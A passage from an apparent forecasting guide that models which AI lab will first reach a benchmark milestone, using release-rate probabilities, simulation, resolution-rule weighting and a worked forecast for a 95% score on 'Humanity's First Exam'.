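On the ECI, the lab that led halfway to a milestone won only about half the time. This is only a rough test of the formula, because halfway in score is not halfway in time, and the lab that leads at the end is not always the first past a milestone. But the formula leaves out several things that lower a real leader's chances. Leaders face more than one rival, they have often just released their best finished model, and a single rival release can erase a lead that small random steps would take months to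 erase.

The formula also leaves out the size of the lead. If the gap is *g* points and typically moves by *s* points in a month, the leader's chance of still leading *m* months later is Φ(g / (s√m)), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With *s* = 2 and four months left, a four-point lead gives 84% and a one-point lead gives 60%. This version works best for forecasting who will lead on a set date, whereas you need a model of releases to forecast who will reach the milestone first.

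### A model based on releases

Suppose that each lab's releases arrive at random, at a steady average rate, and that each one has a fixed chance of passing the milestone. A lab's crossing rate is its releases per month multiplied by that chance:

| Lab | Time between releases | Chance that each passes | Crossing rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 months | 30% | 1/3 × 0.30 = 0.100 |
| B | 2 months | 15% | 1/2 × 0.15 = 0.075 |
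| C | 4 months | 20% | 1/4 × 0.20 = 0.050 |
| Total | | | 0.225 |

In any short period, A is twice as likely as C to pass the milestone. That ratio never changes, so A is also twice as likely as C to be first. With no deadline, each lab's chance of being first is its crossing rate divided by the three labs' combined rate, which gives A 44%, B 33% and C 22%.

A deadline adds the possibility that nobody passes. The chance of no crossing in *m* months is e^(−total rate × m), where e is about 2.718. For six months that is e^(−1.35), or 26%. The labs divide the other 74% in the same proportions as before:

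chance that a lab is first = (its rate / total rate) × (1 − e^(−total rate × m)).

The probabilities of reaching the milestone first within six months are 33% for A, 25% for B and 16% for C, with a 26% chance that no lab reaches it. B releases most often, but A is the favorite because each of its releases is twice as likely to pass as one of B's.

A forecaster who looks at one lab at a time will overestimate its chance of being first. Lab A has a 45% chance of reaching the milestone, such as a score above 50%, within six months (1 − e^(−0.6)), but in more than a quarter of those cases, B or C reaches it first.

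### Relaxing the assumptions

Each row of this table changes one or two assumptions in the example:

| Version | A | B | C | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random release dates, fixed chances | 33% | 25% | 16% | 26% |
| Known dates | 36% | 30% | 10% | 24% |
| Known dates, with A's releases two months earlier | 45% | 24% | 7% | 24% |
| Known dates, with rising chances | 35% | 29% | 13% | 23% |
| Random dates, with shared progress | 30% | 23% | 15% | 32% |
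| Random dates, with a newcomer (3%) | 32% | 24% | 16% | 25% |

In the second row, the release dates are known. B releases after 1, 3 and 5 months, A after 2.5 and 5.5 months, and C after 4. The forecaster takes the releases in order and multiplies each one's chance of passing by the chance that nobody has passed yet. B's first release has a 15% chance of being the first to pass. A's first release then has a 30% chance of passing in the remaining 85% of cases, or 25.5% overall. If A made both its releases two months earlier, its chance of being first would rise from 36% to 45%, although its models would be no better. The chance that nobody passes would stay the same, because the same six releases would still happen.

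Real release dates are rarely known this well. FutureSearch's median forecast for the general availability of Gemini 4's flagship version was 15 June 2027, with only a 10% chance of a date before 15 March. Google was already selling the model in November 2026. Prediction markets came closer, with about an 85% chance of a release by 30 November, according to MindStudio's *Gemini 4 Release Date*. Labs also delay releases. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed GPT-6 Astra's release to add safety testing. A forecaster should therefore use a range of dates for each release.

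**Rising chances.** Later models are usually better, so a fixed chance is too high for the next release and too low for the ones after it. The fourth row uses the same dates as the second but gives A's releases chances of 20% and 40%, and B's 5%, 15% and 25%. The final probabilities barely change, but the chance that some lab passes within three months falls from 49% to 35%. This assumption matters most for questions with short deadlines.

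**Shared progress.** A milestone may prove easier or harder than expected for all labs at once. In the fifth row, the crossing rates are equally likely to be all 50% higher or all 50% lower. The labs' chances keep the same proportions, but the chance of "nobody" rises from 26% to 32%. Forecasters who treat the labs' successes as independent will usually underestimate that chance.

Release dates are not independent either. Euronews' *OpenAI, Meta and xAI unleash flurry of new AI models this week* (2026) describes one cluster in July, and The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026) reports launches by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta within 72 hours in September. If two models in such a cluster reach the milestone, the winner could depend on a few hours' difference in release time or on how fast the benchmark's maintainer works.

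A newcomer could also be first, even though all 23 record-setting models that Epoch AI lists since GPT-4, counting reasoning and non-reasoning models separately, came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Laplace's rule of succession, a common correction for small samples, adds one success and one failure to newcomers' 0 out of 23, which gives 1/25, or 4%. In the example, a newcomer with 4% of the total crossing rate has a 3% chance of being first within six months. The share should probably be higher on a single benchmark, since a specialized model can do well on one test without setting an overall record.

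### Simulating the race

With several of these changes at once, the arithmetic becomes tedious, and it is easier to have a computer play out the race many times:

1. Set the milestone, the deadline and each lab's current best score.
2. Draw the conditions that all labs share in this run, such as which reading of the resolution criteria applies and how hard the remaining tasks are.
3. Draw release dates for each lab from its usual waits, allowing for the time since its last release. Allow for clusters and delays.
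4. Take the earliest release. Draw its gain over the lab's previous best on the logistic scale, where equal steps are comparable near 50% and near 95%. Some gains should be negative, because some releases are worse than the lab's best model.
5. Convert the result to a percentage and add test noise. Keep the lab's highest score so far as its published score.
6. If that score reaches the milestone, record the lab as the winner. Otherwise go to the next release. If the deadline passes, record "nobody".
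7. Repeat the race 10,000 times and count how often each answer occurs.

Dave and colleagues use the rule in step 5 in their simulation of the market for AI evaluation. In it, each test result is a noisy measurement of a lab's true ability, with less noise on benchmarks that have more items. The published score can only go up.

Before relying on a simulation, a forecaster should test it on the simple inputs from the A, B and C example, which should return about 33%, 25%, 16% and 26%. With 10,000 runs, a result of 30% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. More runs would reduce that error but not the error from bad guesses for the inputs, which usually matters far more.

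### When the resolution criteria are uncertain

If a question could resolve under more than one rule, the forecaster calculates each lab's chance under each rule and then takes a weighted average:

chance of a lab = Σ (chance that a rule applies) × (lab's chance under that rule).

For example, ARC Prize verified two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% with the Adapter harness and 62.7% with the Standard harness. In September 2026, a forecaster might have been asked which lab would first reach 80%. If the Adapter score counted, OpenAI had already won. If only the Standard score counted, OpenAI had not yet reached 80% and might have had a 50% chance of getting there first. With a 40% chance that the Adapter score counted, OpenAI's overall chance was 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%.

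Averaging the two scores first would be a mistake, because the average of 81.3% passes the milestone and would make OpenAI look certain to win.

### Combining the model with a base rate and a market price

The release model uses detailed inputs, but most of them are guesses. A base rate comes from real races but doesn't account for what is special about this one. A market price may reflect information that the forecaster lacks. A weighted average of the three is simple and usually safer than any one of them.

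In the A, B and C example, suppose that A is the early leader and that a market gives the prices below:

| Forecast | Weight | A | B | C | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release model | 50% | 33% | 25% | 16% | 26% |
| Base rate | 20% | 37% | 18.5% | 18.5% | 26% |
| Market price | 30% | 45% | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| Combined | 100% | 37% | 22% | 15% | 26% |

Early leaders have won about half of the races that had a winner, but this race has a 26% chance of ending without one, so the base rate applies only to the remaining 74%. A gets half of that, or 37%, and B and C share the other 37%.

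If only one answer in a market can win and the prices add up to 104%, dividing each price by 1.04 brings the total to 100%. The market must have the same deadline and scoring rule as the forecast.

The forecaster chooses the weights by judgment unless they have enough past Brier scores to compare the three methods. A heavily traded market deserves more weight than one with a few hundred dollars behind its prices. If traders already rely on the base rate, giving both the market price and the base rate a large weight counts the same evidence twice.

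Some forecasters combine two forecasts by multiplying their odds and taking the square root, instead of averaging the probabilities. For forecasts of 60% and 99%, an ordinary average gives about 80%, while this method gives about 92%. It works well only if the more confident forecaster really knows something and isn't just overconfident.

### A live forecast: 95% on Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exam's 544 questions are easy for people but that each had stumped at least one model during development. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four similar ones, and each model answers every question six times.

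The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. Each question's result is the chance that four answers drawn from the model's six answers are all correct. That chance is 100% if all six are correct, 33% if five are, 7% if four are, and zero if fewer are. A family's score is the product of its four results, and the final score is the average across families.

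| Best model | One answer right | Four answers to one question right | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

The milestone for this forecast is a score of 95.0% in the last column of the official leaderboard, achieved by a publicly available model between 5 December 2026 and 5 June 2027. The column matters because OpenAI and Google have already passed 95% in the middle one. The top score in the last column, for all 16 answers, was still 92.4% on 4 December, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

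#### How close the labs are

A model can lose the equivalent of 6.8 families and still score 95%. GPT-6.2 Astra loses 10.3, so OpenAI needs to recover about four.

Testing the same model again probably won't be enough, because almost all of Astra's failures come from about a dozen questions that it consistently gets wrong. It answers 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four attempts, and 97.5% correctly every time. If its failures were mostly bad luck, that gap would be much larger.

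More than eight of Astra's 10.3 lost families involve images. About five of them are in the exam's vision category, where longer reasoning doesn't seem to help much. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort added 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only three on vision. Passing the milestone will probably require a new model with better vision.

On the logistic scale, OpenAI needs to gain 0.45 units, Google 1.15 and Anthropic 1.91. OpenAI's last three flagships gained 0.10, 1.45 and 0.88, so two of the three gains would have been large enough. Google gained 1.5 between Gemini 3.8 Flash in early September and Gemini 4 Neon in mid-November, and another gain that size would be enough. Anthropic gained 1.0 between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and it needs almost twice that.

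The last few points could be unusually hard to gain. On the 18 families that test reasoning and language, several models scored 88.9% and none scored higher. A model would get that score by failing two families completely and passing the other 16. Those two families may be very difficult, or their official answers may be wrong.

#### The inputs

OpenAI's last four flagships came out 77, 56 and 75 days apart. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a weekly Japanese newsletter, dates the newest to 17 November, so at the average gap the next two would come out in late January and early April. The dates below for Anthropic and Google are based on their median waits between ECI improvements, which are 70 and 81 days.

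| Expected release | Lab | Chance of passing if nobody has yet |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | Anthropic | 3% |
| Late January | OpenAI | 50% |
| Early February | Google | 15% |
| Mid-March | Another lab | 2% |
| Late March | Anthropic | 10% |
| Early April | OpenAI | 60% |
| Late April | Google | 35% |

The chances are judgments based on the gains above. OpenAI's first chance is 50% rather than two in three because its next release may be a small update. The newcomer's chance is low partly because all 29 models in the study came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so another lab would first need to get a model tested.

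The last input, shared difficulty, is a 30% chance that the remaining questions are much harder than they look. If so, every probability in the table falls to a third of its value.

Working through the list gives OpenAI a 70% chance in the normal case and 32% in the hard case. The weighted averages are 59% for OpenAI, 12% for Google, 6% for Anthropic, less than 1% for another lab and 23% for nobody.

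#### Which input changes the answer most

| Change | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 59% | 12% | 6% | 23% |
| OpenAI's only release is in April, with a 50% chance | 30% | 23% | 9% | 36% |
| OpenAI's two chances are 30% and 40% | 41% | 18% | 7% | 33% |
| OpenAI's two chances are 70% and 80% | 72% | 7% | 5% | 15% |
| The hard case has a 60% chance | 47% | 12% | 5% | 36% |
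| Google's two chances are 30% and 50% | 56% | 20% | 5% | 18% |

The timing of OpenAI's next flagship matters most. If OpenAI misses January and releases only one flagship before the deadline, its chance falls by about half. Such a delay is a real possibility. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on the capabilities of superintelligent AI. FORSMILE reports that OpenAI said it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable model in September. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, so the pause may not affect its next public model.

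The table leaves out changes to the test itself. Rojas' *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (2026) describes a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that the best models still fail. If Google DeepMind adds those tasks to the exam, every lab's score will probably drop. Correcting a few faulty answers could instead raise scores and put GPT-6.2 Astra past 95% without a new release. Google DeepMind, which would decide on these changes, is also one of the competing labs.

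#### The final probabilities

OpenAI counts as the early leader because its GPT-5.5, at 51.7%, was the first tested model to score above the halfway point of 47.5%. The base rate gives OpenAI half of the 77% chance that some lab wins, or 39%, and splits the other half between Google and Anthropic. The base rate gets a weight of only 20% because it doesn't account for how close OpenAI already is. OpenAI's final chance is 0.8 × 58.7% + 0.2 × 38.7%, or 55%.

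| First lab to 95% by 5 June 2027 | Probability |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 55% |
| Google | 13% |
| Anthropic | 9% |
| Another lab | Less than 1% |
| Nobody | 23% |

These probabilities don't take market prices into account, and they should change quickly as models come out. If OpenAI releases a flagship in January and it falls short, OpenAI will have used one of its two expected attempts, and the probability of the hard case will rise from 30% to about 42%. The release model would then give OpenAI 34%, Google 20% and no lab 38%.
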